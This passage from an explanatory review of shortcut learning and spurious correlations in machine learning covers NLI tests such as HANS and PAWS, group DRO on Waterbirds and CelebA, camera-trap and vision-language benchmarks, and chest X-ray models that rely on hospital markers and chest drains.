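McCoy and colleagues write that all the models performed "substantially below chance on this dataset". That is true of the non-entailed half, but on the whole test no model scored below 50%, and BERT scored slightly above it. Flipping all of BERT's answers would lower its score from 55% to 45%, whereas flipping the coloured-digit classifier's answers would raise its score.

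The difference comes from the design of HANS. Every hypothesis in it overlaps with its premise, and half of them are entailed, so the overlap cue falls from being right 89% of the time to 50%, which makes it useless but does not reverse it. As with the forks and spoons, the only change is in how well the cue alone predicts the right answer.

HANS results alone cannot show whether a model follows the overlap rule or always answers "entailment". MNLI rules out a constant answer, since a model that always gave one of three labels could not score 84% there. BERT might still default to "entailment" when a sentence is unfamiliar. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, inserted random characters into 30% of the content words in training pairs that were difficult for BERT. Although this reduced the overlap between the sentences, BERT's accuracy rose by 18 percentage points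 on entailments and fell by 29 on contradictions. The researchers suggest that BERT fell back on whatever overlap remained. Some of the HANS result may therefore reflect a default under uncertainty rather than a firm rule, although this is less likely because HANS uses common words.

Bhargava and colleagues also point out that chance accuracy depends on the label. A program that guessed at random among MNLI's three labels would be right on two thirds of the non-entailed pairs, because two of the labels count as non-entailment. By that standard, a score of 4% on non-entailed subsequences is further below chance than a comparison with 50% suggests.

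### Training on counterexamples

If the models fail because MNLI contains too few exceptions, adding more should help. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, leaving out any pair that appeared in HANS itself, and retrained the models. BERT then scored 100% in all six categories, with no loss of accuracy on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model reached only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, as one would expect of a model that ignores word order.

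A perfect score might only mean that BERT had memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time withholding six of the 30 sentence types from the added data. BERT's accuracy on withheld types still rose from 0% to 100% for swapped subjects and objects, and from 18% to 84% for a type with relative clauses. But on entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors", it fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained passives that did not entail their hypotheses, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT learned a new unstable cue from them, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

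The added training also had mixed results on other people's sentences. In some non-entailed pairs, the first sentence was a comparison such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" and the second swapped the animals. The added training raised BERT's accuracy on these pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### One hundred runs of the same model

BERT's scores on HANS also depend on random choices made in fine-tuning. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random initial weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI pairs. On the HANS lexical overlap pairs where the first sentence does not entail the second,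 they scored between 5% and 55%, averaging 28%.

| Non-entailed HANS pairs | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all types | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| of which subject–object swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| of which passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

So the 0% on subject–object swaps in the original paper was a poor draw, but the low scores on subsequences were typical. An engineer who compared the runs by their MNLI scores would have had no warning of any of this. (The general name for the problem is underspecification: the training data leave several different rules equally good.)

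In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for clusters among these 100 networks. They blended the weights of pairs of networks in varying proportions and measured each blend's loss on MNLI. For some pairs the loss stayed low for every blend, while for others it rose in between. Grouping the networks by the size of this rise gave two clusters. One relied more on the words that the sentences shared, regardless of their order. The other did better on the lexical overlap cases, but its networks tended to do worse on the constituent cases, so neither cluster was free of shortcuts.

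The clustering needs only data from the training source, so it could serve as an early warning. But an engineer would still need a test such as HANS to learn what each cluster gets wrong.

### Paraphrases: under 40% on a whole test

Models trained to detect paraphrases can learn the same shortcut. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, studied models trained on Quora Question Pairs, a set of 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora. In about 1,000 of those pairs, the two questions contain exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of these pairs are paraphrases. To build a harder test, Zhang and colleagues had a program swap words of the same type within a sentence, and kept only the swaps that a language model rated as natural. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" Five people judged each pair, and the dataset includes only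 the pairs on which at least four agreed.

| Model | Quora test | PAWS, trained on Quora only | PAWS, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| Decomposable Attention | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

After training on Quora alone, all six models scored under 40% on the whole PAWS test. These scores are below 50% on a complete two-class test, like those on coloured digits and unlike the near-zero scores on half of HANS, but here the classes are unbalanced. Only 31.3% of the Quora-based PAWS pairs are paraphrases. If the test pairs have the same mix, always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69% and always answering "paraphrase" about 31%, very close to BERT's 33.5%. On a balanced test, a model that called nearly everything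 a paraphrase would have scored about 50%, as on HANS.

Zhang and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is different from the AUC defined earlier. On this measure, a random ranking scores about the same as the share of positives, which is 31% here. The models trained only on Quora scored between 26% and 38%, so their rankings of the PAWS pairs were close to random.

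However, the shortcut itself did become misleading. Assuming that two sentences with the same words are paraphrases was right for 80% of the reordered Quora pairs but only 31% of the PAWS pairs. A model that follows this rule must therefore score below 50% on PAWS, even though it gives every pair the same answer. Twelve thousand PAWS training pairs raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS to 85% without reducing its score on Quora. The bag-of-words model, which almost entirely ignores word order, gained one point.

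### Larger models, longer training and the models of 2025 and 2026

Larger models have mostly solved the lexical-overlap part of HANS, but not every related test. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, and tested them after one and six passes through the MNLI training data. The table shows the median of six runs and adds the average of the two HANS columns.

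| Model | Passes | MNLI | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 53% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 55% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87% |
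| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 91% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96% |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by the gap between accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs. For BERT-base, longer training shrinks that gap from 94 points to 18.5, which they count as a large improvement. But average accuracy rises by only two points, because BERT-base stopped answering "entailment" to everything without learning to tell the two kinds of pair apart. RoBERTa-large did learn to tell them apart, but its MNLI score barely reflects this difference between the models.

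Bhargava and colleagues cite work by Tu and others which found that longer training helps because of the few exceptions in MNLI. Models take longer to learn from these exceptions, and without them extra training does not help. Results also depend on the training program. In Bhargava and colleagues' own experiments on all of HANS, BERT-base averaged 54% with one program and 69% with another, while RoBERTa-large reached 80% and 82%. Four smaller versions of BERT stayed between 50% and 52%. Longer training does not help every run, however. When Juneja and colleagues followed models through training on the Quora pairs, those near the edge of the word-overlap cluster sometimes drifted out of it, but those near its centre became more firmly part of it.

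PAWS was harder. The best model in Bandel and colleagues' comparison, ELECTRA-large, got 93.7% of the paraphrases right but only 42.0% of the non-paraphrases. Its overall accuracy was 56.6%, well below the score from always answering "not a paraphrase". However, its average accuracy over the two classes was 68%, so it relied on more than word overlap.

The weakness persists among smaller fine-tuned models. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, BERT with ordinary ERM scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three non-entailed categories of HANS and 52.4% overall, much as in 2019. The best repair that preserved accuracy on entailed pairs raised the overall score to 65%. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports fine-tuned baselines that answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS, which limits their accuracy to about 55%. The paper also tests models given a formal representation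 of each sentence's meaning. With the representation alone, models answered "entailment" even more often, and with both text and representation they shifted towards "non-entailment". Neither version did better on HANS.

Many current systems answer from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MNLI, so MNLI's shortage of exceptions need not affect them in the same way. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested three such models by deleting all the nouns or all the verbs from the sentences. The table shows how much of each model's margin over chance on MNLI remained after the deletions.

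| Model | Accuracy on intact MNLI pairs | Margin kept without nouns | Margin kept without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 50% |

Without the nouns, a reader cannot tell who did what to whom, yet GPT-4o kept more than half of its margin. It also favoured one label more heavily, with the share of pairs given its most frequent label rising from 38% to 65%. The figures for Mistral are not fully comparable because they are not corrected for this kind of preference. The models may be using cues in the remaining words, or they may have seen the MNLI pairs, which have been public since 2017, during pretraining. Some pairs may also be answerable from the remaining words, in which case answering them is not a fault. Deleting words does not test whether a model mistakes overlap for entailment. That requires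 pairs like those in HANS, where the sentences share words but the grammar does not support entailment. These results are therefore evidence that large models can still answer from partial information, but not that they still have the lexical-overlap weakness seen in 2019.

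## Photographs: rare combinations of object, background and person

HANS and PAWS consist of sentence pairs that researchers built to mislead a model. But a model can also fail on new examples from the same source as its training data if they belong to a rare group, and because the group is rare, these failures barely lower the model's average accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied such failures in photographs of birds and celebrities. They reported both average accuracy and *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst.

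### Waterbirds on land and blond men

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show an ocean or a lake, and the land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

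The other task uses unedited photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The model has to classify the person's hair as blond or dark, and the unstable cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on each task. With ERM and the usual settings, average accuracy on new images was 97.3% for Waterbirds and 94.8% for CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%. Both networks were right on at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, so they had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

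### How the average hides the failure

Suppose a classifier looks only at the background. The table shows how it would do on Waterbirds. (The 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of all waterbirds, so the other group sizes follow approximately.)

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,490 | 73% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 22% | 100% |
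| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 4% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |

This rule has an average accuracy of 95%, although it ignores the bird and gets two groups entirely wrong. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves that ERM can lead a simple two-layer network to such a rule. If the cue is common enough and easier to learn than the core feature, then after an initial period of training the network's average accuracy equals the share of examples on which the cue is right, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

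The smallest group has even less effect on the average. If an otherwise perfect classifier misclassified every waterbird on land, its average accuracy would fall by 1.2 percentage points. In the experiment, errors on 40% of that group account for about 0.5 of the 2.7 points that the network lost. Errors on 59% of the blond men in CelebA also lower the average by about half a point, if the test photographs have the same mix of groups as the training photographs.

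These failures matter more if the rare groups become more common once the model is in use. If only the sizes of the groups change, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the accuracy on the worst group. For the CelebA network, blond men would have to make up about 84% of the photographs before overall accuracy dropped below 50%. A model can therefore do much worse than chance on a rare group even when no realistic change in group sizes would bring its overall accuracy below chance.

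### Which of these scores are below chance?

With the usual settings, only the CelebA score is below chance, and only for one group out of four. Even that result is uncertain. When Sagawa and colleagues searched over more training settings and chose the network with the highest worst-group accuracy on separate validation images, ERM scored 47.8% with a standard error of 3.7 points, which is indistinguishable from guessing. That standard error implies that the test set has only about 180 photographs of blond men, so the original score of 41.1% is about 2.4 standard errors below 50%.

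ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls far below chance under other training settings. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, it fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, it was 6.7%. Both changes are forms of *regularisation*, which limits how closely a network can fit its training examples. The networks could no longer memorise the few exceptions, and errors fell on those first because they hardly affect the average loss that ERM minimises.

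Always giving the same answer cannot explain the network's 6.7% accuracy on its worst group. Its average accuracy was 93.8%. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, the network must have recognised at least 77% of the waterbirds on water, even if all its remaining errors were in that group. The difference in accuracy between the two groups therefore came from the background.

### Training for the worst group

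ERM can trade a large loss on a small group for a small gain on a large one. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \max_{g} \hat{R}_g(f), \qquad \hat{R}_g(f) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. This objective covers every distribution that mixes the same groups in different proportions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when the mixture consists entirely of the worst group.

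During training, the worst group can change from one step to the next, and switching abruptly between groups can make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight $q_g$ that grows gradually when the group's loss is high. At each step, the algorithm draws an example from one of the groups, computes its loss $\ell$, and multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a chosen step size. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight. If four groups start with equal weights and $\eta$ is 0.1, an example with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight from 25% to about 29%. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the method approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss when the losses are convex, but neural networks do not satisfy that condition.

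The table compares the two methods. The strong penalty is 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA.

| Task | Settings | ERM average | Group DRO average | ERM worst group | Group DRO worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | One pass | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
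| CelebA | Usual | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | One pass | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Group DRO needs regularisation because a network that fits every training example already has almost no loss in any group. There is then no worst group left to improve, although the network still fails on new images from the rare groups. With regularisation, the network can't fit everything, and the choice of objective determines which groups it sacrifices. (Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement at the usual settings, but their own results for Waterbirds show a gain of 17 points.)

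Small groups are also easier to overfit, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's number of training examples and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This gives small groups more weight in training than their training loss alone would. With a strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by only one point.

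A simpler remedy is to draw equally often from each group during training. With settings tuned for each method, equal sampling gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO and 63.7% and 47.8% for ERM. Most of the gain on photographs thus comes from giving more weight to rare groups, and the min-max objective adds a few points. The objective made more difference on MNLI, where Sagawa and colleagues grouped the sentence pairs by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. Equal sampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%.

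All these gains depend on knowing the cue and labelling it in every training example, though the labels need not be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Group DRO was then trained with 64 groups, but its accuracy on the worst of the original four was still 78.9%. Choosing lipstick as a label still required someone to suspect a cue related to gender.

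The Waterbirds results also benefit from a validation set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Holding out a random fifth of the skewed data instead would give about 1,200 images, with only about 14 showing waterbirds on land. A single image would then change that group's accuracy by seven points, which makes it hard to choose good settings. Later work reduced the computation needed for such repairs, for example by retraining only a network's last layer.

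### Animals at new camera locations

Unlike the cue that Sagawa and colleagues planted in Waterbirds, the cue in the wildlife photographs of *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) arose naturally. The photographs come from cameras in the American Southwest that are triggered by movement or heat. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes between pictures. Each location also has its own mix of species. If a camera photographs mostly coyotes, for example, its background becomes a cue for coyotes that will be useless elsewhere.

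Beery and colleagues trained a network on images from ten cameras. They tested it on images from the same cameras on other days and from nine new cameras in the same region. The animals belonged to 15 classes, most of them single species.

| Input | Accuracy at familiar cameras | Accuracy at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 80.9% | 59.0% |
| Animal cropped from the image | 91.9% | 80.4% |

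The error rate more than doubles in both rows, but even the lowest accuracy is far above the 7% expected from guessing among 15 classes. The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so a change in how often each class appeared probably does not explain the drop.

The background explains only part of the drop. Cropping removes most of the background and cuts the drop from 22 points to 11, but it also means the network no longer has to find the animal. The cropped images still differ between cameras in lighting, angle and image quality, and some show animals in unfamiliar poses. Beery and colleagues did not separate these causes, so their experiment is stronger evidence that the network fails under a natural shift than that it relies on background.

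Adding more images from the same places helped little. When Beery and colleagues increased the training data for cropped animals from a quarter of the available images to all of them, accuracy at new cameras rose only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten, the most available, also made little difference. Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more cameras.

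Models can do even worse in new regions. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report that accuracy there sometimes falls "catastrophically" because the backgrounds change and some species are new. They propose combining a general animal detector with a small set of labelled images from the new region. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the 2018 photographs with images from the Serengeti to study shifts between regions.

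### Cues in real images for large vision-language models

Large vision-language models answer questions about images in words. They learn from huge and varied collections, so nobody can list every cue in their training data and label the groups. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, worked backwards from errors instead. Their benchmark, SpuriVerse, came out of five steps:

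1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a misleading cue could explain each error, and which one. This left 1,717 questions.
3. Human annotators checked the explanations and accepted 194.
4. For each of the 194, an image generator produced ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. If an umbrella had misled GPT-4o about the weather, for instance, both sets would show sunshine, but only one would contain umbrellas.
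5. Yang and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower on the images with the cue. This left 124 questions, each about a different cue.

Each set has only ten images, so some questions may have passed the last step by luck. If a model's true accuracy were 80% on both sets, chance would produce a gap of at least 30 points about 8% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would show such a gap about 22% of the time. But 64% of the questions passed, so luck cannot explain most of the gaps.

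Random guessing scores 40.7% on SpuriVerse, presumably because many questions have only two options. The table shows eight of the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested. The ordinary questions are a random sample from the same source benchmarks.

| Model | 124 original images | 1,240 generated images with the cue | 1,240 ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
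| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.0% | 24.6% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original images. GPT-4o's low score is a result of the selection, because every question was based on one of its errors. The two best models scored three points below chance, which is within the margin of error for 124 questions. But LLaVA-1.5, which was not used to select the questions, scored more than four standard errors below chance, so different models share at least some wrong answers.

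The generated images are a fairer test because GPT-4o had not already failed on them, although the last filter still favoured cues that misled at least one of three models. Seven of the 15 models scored above chance on these images and eight scored below. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the images being simpler than the originals.

SpuriVerse resembles the non-entailed half of HANS more than the reversed colours in Colored MNIST. It collects cases in which a usually helpful cue points to the wrong answer, so a low score doesn't mean the cue has reversed outside the benchmark. Such cases seem to be rare. The 194 errors that the annotators confirmed are 1.7% of GPT-4o's errors and 0.35% of the questions, although GPT-4o may have missed others when it screened its own mistakes. Only a very small fraction of the cases in *MVI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of misleading images,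 involve spurious correlations.

### What prompting and fine-tuning changed

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 25.0%. Warning it about misleading features, and asking it to describe them before answering, raised accuracy to 41.9%, about the level of guessing. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by two points.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two smaller models on some of the cues and tested them on others, averaging the results over five random splits.

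| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-11B, original images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original images | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Original images | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with cues | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

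Training on the generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unfamiliar cues but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to ignore misleading cues in general, and suggest that they had partly relied on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. If so, the drop is unsurprising, because a cue that is usually right helps with ordinary questions.

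Part of the gain, however, may come from a new unstable cue in the benchmark, the position of the correct answer. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) found that option B is correct for more than 60% of the SpuriVerse questions. A model could therefore score over 60% on unfamiliar cues just by learning to answer "B", which would also lower its accuracy on ordinary questions if their answers are more evenly spread. Yang and colleagues do not describe shuffling the options. Repeating the fine-tuning with shuffled options would show how much of the gain comes from answer position.

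The 15 models date from 2023 to 2025, so their scores don't show how the systems of late 2026 perform. Researchers in 2026 still treated the problem as open. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tests 194 image-text matching models from 16 families and reaches the conclusion in its title. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) links the problem to hallucination. If an object often appears against a certain background in training, a model may report the object when only the background is there. The paper proposes removing such associations from a trained model.

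*SPELUNKA* (2026) addresses a limitation of group DRO, the need to know the cue in advance, by drawing candidate cues from the images. One model writes a caption for each image, and another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings that the caption mentions. After merging terms with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television", the method checks which of them a vision-language model wrongly associates with the target of a query. The method would miss a cue that the captions never mention.

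## Chest X-rays and sepsis alerts: models used at other hospitals

Hospitals differ much as the camera locations in the wildlife study do. Each has its own scanners, mix of patients and way of recording a diagnosis, so a cue that helps at one hospital may be useless at the next. The meaning of the label often changes between hospitals too, so a model's performance may drop because the cues have changed or because the label has. Most of the studies below report AUC, for which 0.5 is chance.

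### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.0% of the Indiana images, which they used only for testing. The table gives the AUC on new images.

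| Training hospitals | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Every score is well above chance. The two networks trained at a single hospital scored 0.055 and 0.085 lower when each was tested at the other's hospital. Their scores fell less in Indiana, and those drops could be luck, because the Indiana images include only 39 cases of pneumonia.

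The network trained at both hospitals had an unusually high AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, which makes its fall to 0.815 at Indiana look like the largest loss. Its 0.815 was still the best score there, and on images from NIH alone or Mount Sinai alone it did about as well as the other networks did on images from their own hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled images come from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the images without pneumonia do. A model that predicted pneumonia from the hospital alone would therefore have an AUC of about (0.91 + 0.80)/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model, which is higher than either single-hospital network scored on images from its own hospital.

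A network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right, but it did not need them, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers and different rates of pneumonia, so even a model trained and used in a single hospital can learn this kind of cue.

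Zech and colleagues tested whether networks use these differences by building five datasets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The second column of the table is calculated from the pneumonia rates.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital identity alone | Network's AUC, pooled training hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
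|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospital revealed about the diagnosis, the better the network did on the pooled images and the worse it did in Indiana. (The Indiana scores have margins of error of about 0.09, so the decline there is less certain than the rise at home.)

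Hospital identity could stop helping in Indiana, but it could hardly make the ranking of patients worse, because all the images came from the same source and adding the same amount to every patient's score leaves the ranking unchanged. For the cue to reverse, the network would have to be tested on patients from both training hospitals with the pneumonia rates swapped. A model that learned only hospital identity from the first dataset in the table would have an AUC of 0.24 on the last.

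The hospitals also labelled pneumonia differently. At Mount Sinai, a program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia, even as a possibility. In Indiana, curators labelled the images by hand, and all the patients were outpatients. The losses in the first table therefore reflect changes in both the images and the meaning of "pneumonia". The experiment with five datasets is easier to interpret because each hospital kept its labelling method throughout and only the rates varied.

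The same networks look much worse when judged by accuracy. The Mount Sinai network was right on only 9.9% of the Indiana images, although its AUC there was 0.756. Zech and colleagues had set the threshold to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might, and at that threshold the network wrongly flagged 91% of the patients without pneumonia. Even on images from the NIH, the NIH network had an accuracy of 25.5%. As with the low-threshold screen in the first section, these low accuracies are not evidence of a reversed cue.

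### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Anything that differed between the collections therefore predicted the label perfectly, a stronger link than colour had in Colored MNIST. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive images from a public repository of images taken from scientific articles and other web sources, and 112,120 negative images from NIH.

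The networks did very well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. If this means half of the margin over chance, a network with a perfect AUC of 1 on the original collections would have fallen to 0.75 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on new images from the same source and poorly on the original collections, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to be safer to train on because the positive and negative images came from the same region.

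The drop in performance remained when DeGrave and colleagues used simpler models, and when they relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. The original Spanish labels could have explained part of the drop because they came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray. Images in scientific articles, by contrast, probably show clear signs of disease.

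They then looked for the cues in three ways:

- Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, highlighted the lungs but also the left–right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders.
- A generative network learned to redraw negative images so that they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. It altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often added or removed markers too.
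- Direct edits tested whether the suspected cues affected the output. In one pair of images, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches, only four raised the negative image's odds by more.

The edits are the strongest of the three pieces of evidence because they change the cue without changing the lungs. They also suggest why performance stayed above chance. The markers had no consistent relation to COVID-19 in the Spanish images, but patient positioning was related to the disease in the same way in both datasets, so that cue still helped. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance, and that a good score at a new hospital does not prove that a model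 relies on them.

More careful data collection removes some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had compiled, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. Performance can also fall when the hospital stays the same. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on its original dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset, which came from the same institution but extended almost a year later.

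### Chest drains: a cue produced by treatment

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, and the tube is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) reports that most of the images labelled pneumothorax in its data showed such a drain, and that the classifier did far worse on the cases without one than its overall score suggested. These cases matter most because the patients have not yet been treated.

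*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) supports the explanation that models use the chest drain itself to predict a pneumothorax. The models' confidence in that diagnosis was higher when a drain was present, in both men and women, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

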